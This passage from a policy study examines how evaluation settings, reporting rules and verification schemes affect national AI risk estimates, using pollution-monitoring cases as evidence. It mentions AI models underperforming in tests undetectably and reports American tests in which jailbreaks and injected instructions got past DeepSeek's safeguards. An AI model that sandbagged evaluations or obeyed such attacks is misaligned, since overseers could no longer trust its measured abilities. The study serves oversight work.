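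Models may also underperform in tests without anyone instructing them to, and testers cannot yet detect this reliably. This differs from a state choosing weak settings because it can mislead even an assessor who wants the true figure. A state that picks a weak setting could rerun the test with a stronger one to see the result.

### The joint test of agents

Nine of the network's ten members, all except the United States, had already measured how much some of these settings matter. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in January. The testers hid the models' names and said they cared more about the method than about what the models could do, so no state's reputation depended on the scores. The variation they found is roughly what honest testers would produce.

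Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part with two openly released models, Model E and Model F. They used two sets of hacking exercises, Intercode and the much harder Cybench. In each of Intercode's 79 tasks, the model has to find a hidden string of text. All three teams started with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They then changed one setting at a time.

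The prompt made a modest difference. On Intercode, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts with the baseline prompt and 62.0% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. That instruction hardly changed Model F's success rate, but a prompt containing one worked example lowered it from 56.5% to 50.8%. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect of the prompt when they fitted a statistical model to all the runs. Their analysis combined Intercode with Cybench, where both models failed about nine times in ten whatever the prompt, so it may have diluted a real effect, but the drops may also be due to chance. An assessor who tried all three prompts on Intercode and reported the worst result would have lowered the measured success rate by only five or six percentage points.

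The choice of scoring rule can change the measured result far more. Suppose a model solves a task in three of its ten attempts. The task counts as 0.3 if the tester averages the attempts, as 1 if a single success is enough, and as 0 if the model must succeed most of the time. Such mixed results were common on Intercode, occurring on 39 of the 79 tasks for Model E and 45 for Model F. The share of tasks solved at least once was therefore higher than the share solved every time, by 49 percentage points for Model E and 57 for Model F.

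The right scoring rule depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants an assistant for its accounts department cares whether the model succeeds every time, but a criminal who can try ten times, and can see when an attack has worked, needs only one success. In its guidance, the network advises testers to match the rule to their purpose and mentions worst-case statistics for risk assessment. In a test of dangerous ability, the worst case is the model's best attempt, but an official could easily take the phrase to mean its worst attempt.

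Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 mattered for only one model. Model E tried more varied approaches, but its average score fell by about 39 per cent. Model F's scores changed little, perhaps because its other sampling settings already limited how random it could be. (The summary of findings swaps the two models, and UK AISI's account repeats the swap, but the detailed results consistently name Model E.) Removing one of the agents' tools had no significant effect overall, because the agents usually found another way to run the same commands.

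Many failures had causes outside the model. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or blocked internet access, in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. One task referred to a file by the wrong name, and that error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could have worked around some of these faults, so the percentages overstate how many failures the faults caused.

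Almost all such faults lower the score, though a few raise it, for example when a model finds the answers online or has seen the questions in training. An honest but hurried team will therefore mostly underestimate the danger, so a run of low scores is weak evidence that a team did so on purpose. This weakens the check for bias described at the start, which relies on honest errors falling in both directions.

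The joint test also covered fraud and leaks of private information, in nine languages. Two language models graded the agents' conduct, and human annotators checked their grades. One grader disagreed with the humans about whether an agent had behaved safely in about 23 per cent of cases, and the other in about 28 per cent. In most languages the graders were more lenient than the humans because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. A state that relied on such graders alone would probably report its agents as safer than human reviewers would judge them to be. The network now tells evaluators to check these graders against human judgements on a sample.

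### Larger computing budgets

In the joint test, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Model E got stuck restating the same plan in more than half of all its attempts, and extra tokens only let it do so for longer. So although it used up its allowance in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench, this does not necessarily mean that it needed more. Seah and colleagues advised testers to find the point where more tokens stop helping and set the limit beyond it, but warned that more capable models might behave differently.

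More capable models solved more cyber tasks when testers allowed them more tokens. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular, using models released up to November 2025. The models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the institute's example, a model that scores 5 per cent at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the same pattern in simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system, with no sign of a plateau.

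McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the same institute, then gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on tests of software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included the institute's data on cyber tasks. On each test, every model had the same tools and could submit answers repeatedly. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets in mathematics, expert knowledge and one of the software tests, but levelled off early in medicine. Newer models generally gained more from a large budget than older ones.

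UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models on the institute's cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If states agreed that a horizon of 8 hours triggered burdensome duties, the token limit would determine whether these models reached that threshold. No model completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

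The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so horizons double in less than two-thirds of the time. If a treaty fixed the token limit, tests would therefore understate what models can do by more each year, even if the limit had been generous when states signed.

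McFadyen and colleagues agree that results at low budgets are useful for judging what poorly resourced people could do. For hacking, though, most criminals' lack of a national laboratory's budget is a weak excuse for testing only at low budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in the institute's suite would cost about $3,550 at that average. Testing the newest models on the longest tasks costs more, but a government that regulates those models can afford it, and so can many criminals.

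A better objection is that generous tests can exaggerate danger. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task both with and without telling the model whether each answer was correct. A hacker gets that kind of feedback, because the break-in either works or fails, but someone growing a pathogen may wait weeks for an ambiguous result. UK AISI thinks the gains from more computing may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. It also warned in March that results from METR, the evaluation organisation, suggested the pattern might not hold for all software tasks. A fair test would give the model about as much feedback as a real attacker would have.

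McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report scores as a curve over a wide range of budgets instead of a single number. A curve still rising at the largest budget tested shows that the test stopped too early. A state could still produce the curve with a poor prompt, but it could no longer hide a low token limit.

### Two set-ups for one puzzle test

The largest recent example of a set-up effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to dangerous abilities. It is a collection of small games, made by the non-profit ARC Prize, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard set-up and 100 per cent in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

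In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when that gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives detailed results for an earlier version of the model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
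| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard set-up but by only about 3 in the adapted one. An assessor who tested reasoning effort only in the adapted set-up would conclude that it hardly matters. In general, testers cannot measure the effect of each setting once and assume that it holds when they change the others. The best run in the adapted set-up also scored higher than the best standard run while costing less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

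ARC Prize defends both set-ups. The standard one makes comparisons fair by giving every company's model the same plain interface. The adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize used to report only standard scores, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes, and now publishes both, clearly labelled. For a risk estimate, the adapted score is usually the better guide, because people who misuse a model will probably use it in the form its developer sells. A state could still cite fairness between companies as its reason for reporting the lower, standard score.

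OpenAI itself had pressed for the higher figure. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent in the standard set-up, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explained that the test was discarding the model's reasoning and cutting off its history. The company had good reason to find and publicise these faults, since a high score on a famous puzzle test helps promote the model. If a test of bioweapons knowledge had the same faults, the developer would be the most likely to notice them but would gain nothing by reporting them.

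### American tests of Chinese models

A state seems less likely to be lenient when testing a rival's models than when testing its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has tested several Chinese models, mostly by running them and American models on the same benchmarks.

CAISI's first report on the Chinese company DeepSeek came out in September 2025. In NIST's announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, malicious instructions were 12 times more likely to hijack one DeepSeek model than American ones. When testers used tricks to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests, while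 American models complied with 8 per cent. CAISI also found that an American model of similar performance cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best.

In May 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so no developer could have trained on their questions. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. It also found that the model was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

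Another report covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI put the model's hacking ability close to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and below that of newer American models. The report gives confidence intervals and has a place for the developer's own results, but Z.ai had published none for hacking, so there was no Chinese figure to compare with the American one.

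DeepSeek or the Chinese government could object first to the choice of questions. CAISI measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. A test built from one government's talking points cannot show whether a model repeats another's. CAISI could reply that its job is to warn American users about foreign influence, and that it runs American models through the same questions. Both points are fair, but they confirm that national interest shaped the choice of subject.

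A second objection is that a test may bring out one model's abilities better than another's. CAISI ran the American models in its DeepSeek comparison at their highest reasoning settings, which is the right way to measure ability if the Chinese model is tested equally well. Using identical settings would not guarantee equally good tests. ARC Prize used the same plain interface for every company's models, and it still held OpenAI's back. American testers probably also know American models better, so they could unintentionally underrate a Chinese one. Private benchmarks reduce the advantage of models that have memorised public questions, but outsiders cannot rerun them to check the result.

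Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without a seller's filters, so differences between their security figures and those of closed models may reflect how the companies distribute their models as much as how they trained them. These differences still affect users, whatever the cause.

The evidence of national bias is fairly strong in the choice of subjects and the publicity, but weak in the scores. Lutnick's statement was promotional, but CAISI also reported two findings that were unwelcome to American companies: DeepSeek had overtaken an American rival on cost, and GLM-5.2 was level with a recent Anthropic model on hacking. An agency that skewed its measurements to favor American industry would have had good reason to avoid both findings. CAISI could still have run the Chinese models at a small disadvantage without anyone noticing, including CAISI itself.

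A rival's tests can also understate a model's danger. A state that wants to show its lead has a reason to find a competitor's models weak, and a weak model looks less dangerous. If CAISI underrated a Chinese model's hacking ability, the Chinese government could cite the American figure to support its own low estimate.

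## What audit experiments and outside measurements show about false reporting

A rival government's tests can be biased too, so it matters which kinds of check have reduced false reporting. The best evidence comes from pollution control, where researchers have compared reported figures with independent measurements and, in one case, randomly assigned a new system of checks.

### The audit trial in Gujarat

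Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly audit. An audit firm visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Factories normally choose and pay their own auditors, as European carmakers did with technical services. The rules looked strict on paper, since the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

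Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions, the researchers randomly placed about half under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors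 whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of factories under the old rules, to see how honestly auditors were reporting. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these factories met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, probably because some auditors wrote down a safe figure without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

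The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest firms. Even under the new rules, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

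About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was lower at the factories under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

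The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. This is probably because the regulator was far more likely to act against severe violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. Factories seem to have responded to honest audits only when they expected the regulator to act on the results.

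### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together at the same factories, so the trial measures only their combined effect. They had too few factories to test each change alone, and they expected the changes to depend on each other. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a lenient firm will win more work even when a central fund pays the fee. And if nobody rechecks the readings, the factory can bribe whichever auditor it gets.

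The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, because it began a year later. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other factories stayed roughly flat. This suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, and something else could have changed that winter. There is also some evidence that rechecks improved accuracy. Late in the trial, auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old rules if the engineers had recently rechecked one of those auditors' clients.

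The test lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. In a typical year, about 30 per cent of factories in each group filed no audit, although correcting for this hardly changed the effect on false readings. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

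### Automatic air monitors in China

In China, city environmental bureaus measured air pollution and reported it to the central government, which judged city leaders partly on the results. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, found that about half of the cities they studied had reported dubious particle levels between 2001 and 2010. The evidence was a suspicious break in those cities' data at the cut-off for an official "blue-sky day".

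The first well-known outside readings came from the American embassy in Beijing, which began posting hourly measurements of fine particles in 2008. Consulates in four other cities followed. The American readings were usually higher than the official ones, and many people stopped trusting the official figures. Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann later confirmed in *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021) that the American and local stations' data differed by more than chance would explain. The Chinese government tightened its air quality standards in 2012 and then automated its monitoring stations, with deadlines for different groups of cities between January 2013 and November 2014.

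An automated station sent its readings to the central government and the public in real time, so a city could no longer leave out a smoggy afternoon or lower a figure before passing it on. The equipment that measured PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, so better instruments cannot explain a sudden rise in the PM10 figures.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, so the air had probably not become dirtier. The higher readings lasted through the following year. The researchers used the later data to estimate that true PM10 before automation had been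 about 29 per cent higher than reported.

The dishonesty varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 that the researchers could examine individually, 33 showed a clear jump, and in 12 the estimated jump was more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. Officials also seem to have concentrated on PM10, which mattered most to them because it determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

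One weakness of the method is that cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have picked a season that would hide the jump. But the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited until the deadline. Another weakness is that 49 cities had stopped reporting for more than two months before the switch, though leaving them out did not change the overall result.

### How Chinese cities won over the new operators

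Automation took the reporting away from city officials, but they still ran the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how some sprayed water near the sensors and how officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private companies. It chose the companies by tender, decided which cities each would cover and paid them itself. The Gujarat researchers had used outside assignment and central payment in much the same way.

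Cities responded by giving the companies other work. Fisman and colleagues studied pairs of cities and companies that did business with each other between 2015 and 2018. Before the reform, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5 per cent. After it, the chance that a city hired the company running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points compared with its chance of hiring the other five. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

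After a city signed such a contract, the pollution its stations reported fell, but satellite estimates did not. The city also took fewer air pollution enforcement actions against factories within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the cities with these contracts.

The evidence of a bargain is indirect. A company may win local work because its staff already know the city, and satellite estimates are less precise than readings on the ground. But a contract awarded for innocent reasons would not explain why only the ground readings fell. Duflo and colleagues had warned that side payments could easily undermine higher pay for auditors if nobody rechecked the auditors' readings. In China the side payment could be an ordinary public contract, which is much harder to prohibit than a bribe.

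### Scheduled monitoring in the United States

American air monitors can mislead even when every reading is correct. Many stations collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch, so daily sampling is expensive. In 1993 the EPA, the federal regulator, estimated that a station cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and about $21,000 to run every sixth day. It allowed many stations to run intermittently and published the sampling schedule in advance.

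Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on days when monitoring was scheduled with the air on other days. Around stations that ran every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on scheduled days. The gap was more than 7 per cent when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal standard, and almost zero when the same county's air had been good. Daily stations had no such gap, and it disappeared when an intermittent station closed. The weather and the working week are therefore unlikely to explain it.

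Factories were probably not the only ones responding to the monitoring schedule. Local governments issue warnings that ask people to pollute less on high-pollution days, and Zou found that cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a scheduled monitoring day. This is a very mild form of permitted exploitation, since a warning is lawful and does clean the air for a day, but it still makes the year's average air quality look better than it was.

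More recently, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution around stations that ran every third day was about 9 per cent higher on the days when they were off. It reached no conclusion about stations on the six-day schedule that Zou had studied. The result is less reliable than Zou's because the analysis did not exclude wildfires. Its pollution data also combined satellite observations with readings from ground stations, so it was not fully independent of the stations it was meant to check. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the inspector general.

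The agency nevertheless stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024 and promised a tool to screen for suspicious stations by January 2026. Withholding the calendar should make it harder for factories to time their emissions. But state and local agencies run the stations and still need the calendar, and Zou's evidence on warnings points to local governments. Unpredictable tests, like the road tests of cars, work best when the party being tested does not also run the instruments.

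Real-time data can help polluters as well as regulators. In 2017 Texas gave a company near real-time readings from the state's air monitors. The company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor recorded less pollution.

### CFC-11 and the atmospheric stations

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect that layer, banned its production from 2010. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so some emissions are expected even if everyone obeys the ban.

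Scientists can estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions without relying on government reports, because they can measure how much of the gas is in the air and know roughly how fast it breaks down. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. If the total falls by only 31,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must have been 69,000 tonnes.

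From 2013 the concentration of CFC-11 fell more slowly than scientists expected. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of America's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported the slowdown, which suggested new, unreported production, according to Scimex's *Global CFC-11 emissions in decline*. Science News' *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer* puts average world emissions at 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018, compared with about 52,000 in 2008–2012.

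Because a world total does not show where the gas comes from, researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to eastern China to detect plumes of polluted air before they disperse. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined these readings with computer models of how the wind had carried the gas. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain that the increase came mainly from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions from eastern China in 2014–2017 were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher than before.

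The studies and other investigations led the Chinese government to crack down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Using the same two stations, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019. World emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. Unlike in Gujarat, there was no comparison group, so nobody can separate the effect of the crackdown from that of the publicity. But the fall came so soon after the exposure that it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

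Researchers traced only about half of the world increase to eastern China. On the averages above, the share would be 41 per cent (7,000 of 17,000 tonnes). The rest could have come from other parts of China or from other countries, too far from any station for its plumes to be detected. World emissions returned to their old level in 2019, so most of the untraced increase seems to have stopped as well. More of it may therefore have come from China than the two stations could detect, but the timing does not prove this.

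The measurements also could not show who was to blame. Factories may have made the gas without the government's knowledge, in which case China's official reports would have been wrong but not falsified. The extra emissions began around 2013, but scientists did not report them until 2018 and did not publish their source until 2019.

Researchers could detect the emissions because CFC-11 has no significant natural source, lasts for decades and spreads through the whole atmosphere. Montzka's later study used two independent networks of stations around the world, so a government that wanted to hide the gas would have had to tamper with instruments in several other countries. It is much less clear whether AI development produces any comparable signal.

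### Who checked whom, and with what authority

The table compares the main cases. For China, it describes the automation of the stations, before the private companies took over.

| | Gujarat audits | Chinese air stations | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was checked | Private auditors and the factories they audited | City governments | A state bound by a treaty |
| Who paid for the check | A central fund raised for the study | Higher levels of government | Research bodies, largely outside China |
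| What was measured | Pollution at each factory | Particles in city air | Gas in the atmosphere |
| What followed detection | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors, and a risk of penalties for very dirty factories | Higher official pollution figures | Publicity, then a government crackdown |

In each case, the party being checked had no say over who paid for the check. That alone was not enough, since Chinese cities later found a way to reward operators whom the central government was paying. The strongest results came where someone also compared the reports with a second measurement. This works well for inputs, because another engineer can measure the true particle level in a factory's smoke. It would not settle a dispute over a tolerance parameter such as Norway's tuning level for whales.

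The Gujarat and Chinese reforms also relied on a higher authority. Gujarat's regulator could require factories to accept an assigned auditor and could close them down. China's central government could take over the cities' stations and had influence over city leaders' careers. States in a treaty usually have no authority above them with such powers, and they have to consent to any review in advance. EU governments, whose consent was needed, refused in 2005 to give Eurostat the powers of an auditor. The 80 per cent fall in false readings in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to what the same reform would achieve among states.

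The CFC-11 case is the closest of these to a check on a sovereign state, but it was politically easy. The Chinese government had to act against factories that were breaking the ban, which it could do without giving up anything it openly wanted. It would have had much more reason to dispute the measurements if the gas had come from its own programme.

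## Designing a review of national AI risk estimates

Most checks on a state's AI risk estimate would need that state's consent, unlike the atmospheric monitoring that exposed China's CFC-11 emissions. Each extra check gives the state another reason to refuse, so anyone designing a review has to work out how much checking is enough.

### How much detection deters

A state benefits from understating its AI risk if the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. Suppose a state gains 10 units from a false estimate and loses 40 if reviewers catch it, including the duties it was trying to avoid. The chance of detection must then exceed 25 per cent to deter the state, because at 25 per cent the expected loss only equals the gain.

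Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier AI development between two rival powers. In the main example, a country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from secretly breaking it and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time. Undetected cheating gains 0.7, and detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a detection rate of about 32 per cent is enough to deter cheating. Gan chose these values for illustration, but they show that detection need not be nearly certain to deter. A rate that deters cheating may not prevent it, however, because a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

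Reviewers can reach such rates by checking a random sample of inputs. If 4 of an estimate's 40 inputs are false and reviewers pick 10 at random, they have about a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one false input. The chance that they miss all four is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30 per cent.

This assumes that the state cannot predict which inputs the reviewers will draw, and that the reviewers recognise any false input they draw. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of exposure falls to about 42 per cent. Reviewers can also draw only from the inputs on the list, so they cannot draw a damaging test result that the state never filed.

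A state could also falsify only one input, and would naturally choose the one that lowers its estimate most. Reviewers who draw 10 of the 40 inputs at random would have a 25 per cent chance of checking it, which is exactly the break-even rate. They should instead always check the most influential inputs, which a sensitivity table would identify, and draw the rest at random. If they always check the top five and draw another five from the remaining 35, they are certain to check a false value among the top five and have a one in seven chance of checking a single false value elsewhere.

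Sampling inputs does not prevent permitted exploitation, in which a state picks the gentlest test and the most favourable parameters that the rules allow. The estimate could be far too low even if all 40 inputs were true. Only changing the rules can stop this, for example by fixing the length of a test or the way to combine experts' answers. Reviewers can help by reporting which gaps in the rules states have used.

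### Reading the paperwork and repeating the tests

The cheapest check is peer review of documents. Experts from other states would check the assessor's working for missing systems, inconsistent figures and parameters that the evidence does not support. Because they would see only documents, a state could deceive them with false ones that agree with one another. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside oversight, which is also true of self-reporting by states.

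Another state's institute could repeat the tests, which would expose false scores and weak elicitation. Its testers would have to run the model themselves, preferably without its safeguards. The state under review could still deceive them by handing over a weaker version of the model. A difference between the tested and released versions would not prove bad faith, because developers also change models between outside testing and release for ordinary reasons.

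A digital fingerprint could solve much of this problem. A chip computes a short code from the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) and software, once during the test and again when people use the model, and an inspector compares the two codes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as nearly solved in theory but doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-funded state. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*, report that two rival companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models, without such technology.

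An assessor could also register its test settings and its panel of experts in advance, which the international network already describes as best practice for tests. This would stop the assessor from choosing among results afterwards, and reviewers would need almost no access, only a dated filing. A state could still run a private trial first and then register whichever settings gave the lowest risk estimate.

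Tamper-evident records of every run would make private trials harder to hide. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong favours combining such records with tests that third parties can repeat, and notes that neither has to reveal a model's weights. Registration also somewhat limits permitted exploitation, because other states can object to a three-day test before anyone knows the score.

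### Visitors, inspectors and whistleblowers

In an exchange of teams, assessors from one state would work for some months inside another's institute. They could see how their hosts make judgement calls and whether a ministry intervenes, details that may never appear in the paperwork. The host would have to give them desks, security clearances and access to meetings. It could defeat the exchange by making the real decisions elsewhere, and visitors who get on well with their hosts may become lenient even if the hosts don't deceive them.

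In a random inspection, inspectors arrive at short notice, choose some inputs, and ask for the original logs and the people who ran the tests. They can catch false figures that a document review would miss. The obvious way for a state to resist is to delay the inspectors or declare the records secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a breach, and that nuclear inspectors already presume such a refusal is a sign of a breach.

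Whistleblowers can reveal what inspectors would not think to ask about, such as an undeclared model or an unfiled test. To hide such things, a developer would have to keep many people quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that employees regularly visit an office that the reviewers have secured, and that all visits last the same amount of time, so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. During the visit, employees could compare the official declarations with what they know.

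A state can reduce the risk of whistleblowing by confining the secret to a few loyal people. Training a hidden model takes a large team, but an official who changes one parameter in an estimate may need only two or three accomplices. Whistleblowing is therefore probably more useful for exposing hidden models than altered parameters, and it may become less useful as AI does more of the research and fewer people know about each model. Whistleblower protection should also cover the assessor's own staff, because Greece prosecuted the statistician who published its correct deficit.

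### Computing facilities and incident records

Reviewers can also check scope by monitoring computing facilities. If they know where a state's AI chips are and roughly how the chips are being used, the state cannot easily leave a large model out of its estimate. This would require chip inventories, visits to data centres, and logs or meters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip.

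A state could try to avoid detection by spreading its work over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. They prefer to track the chips from the few factories that can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) criticises earlier work for not assessing how little computing a violation can need before verification becomes infeasible. That gap matters more now that developers train some leading models with less compute than outsiders assumed.

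Reviewers could also compare past estimates with what happened later. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so states would have to forecast lesser events as well. Suppose a state estimates an average of two serious cases of AI misuse a year, and six occur in one year. If the estimate were right and the cases independent, six or more would occur in only about one year in 60, so the estimate was probably too low. The comparison comes too late for the models already assessed, but it can correct the next estimate.

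This check requires honest incident reports, and a state could defeat it by recording AI incidents as ordinary crimes or not recording them at all. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States and China have proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Reports from countries where the victims live would be harder for the responsible state to suppress.

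### What research on verification covers

Most research on AI verification concerns limits on development, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart examine how to locate AI chips and how to confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run. They also examine how to confirm that a model evaluation is authentic, which is the only one of the three tasks that comes close to checking a risk estimate.

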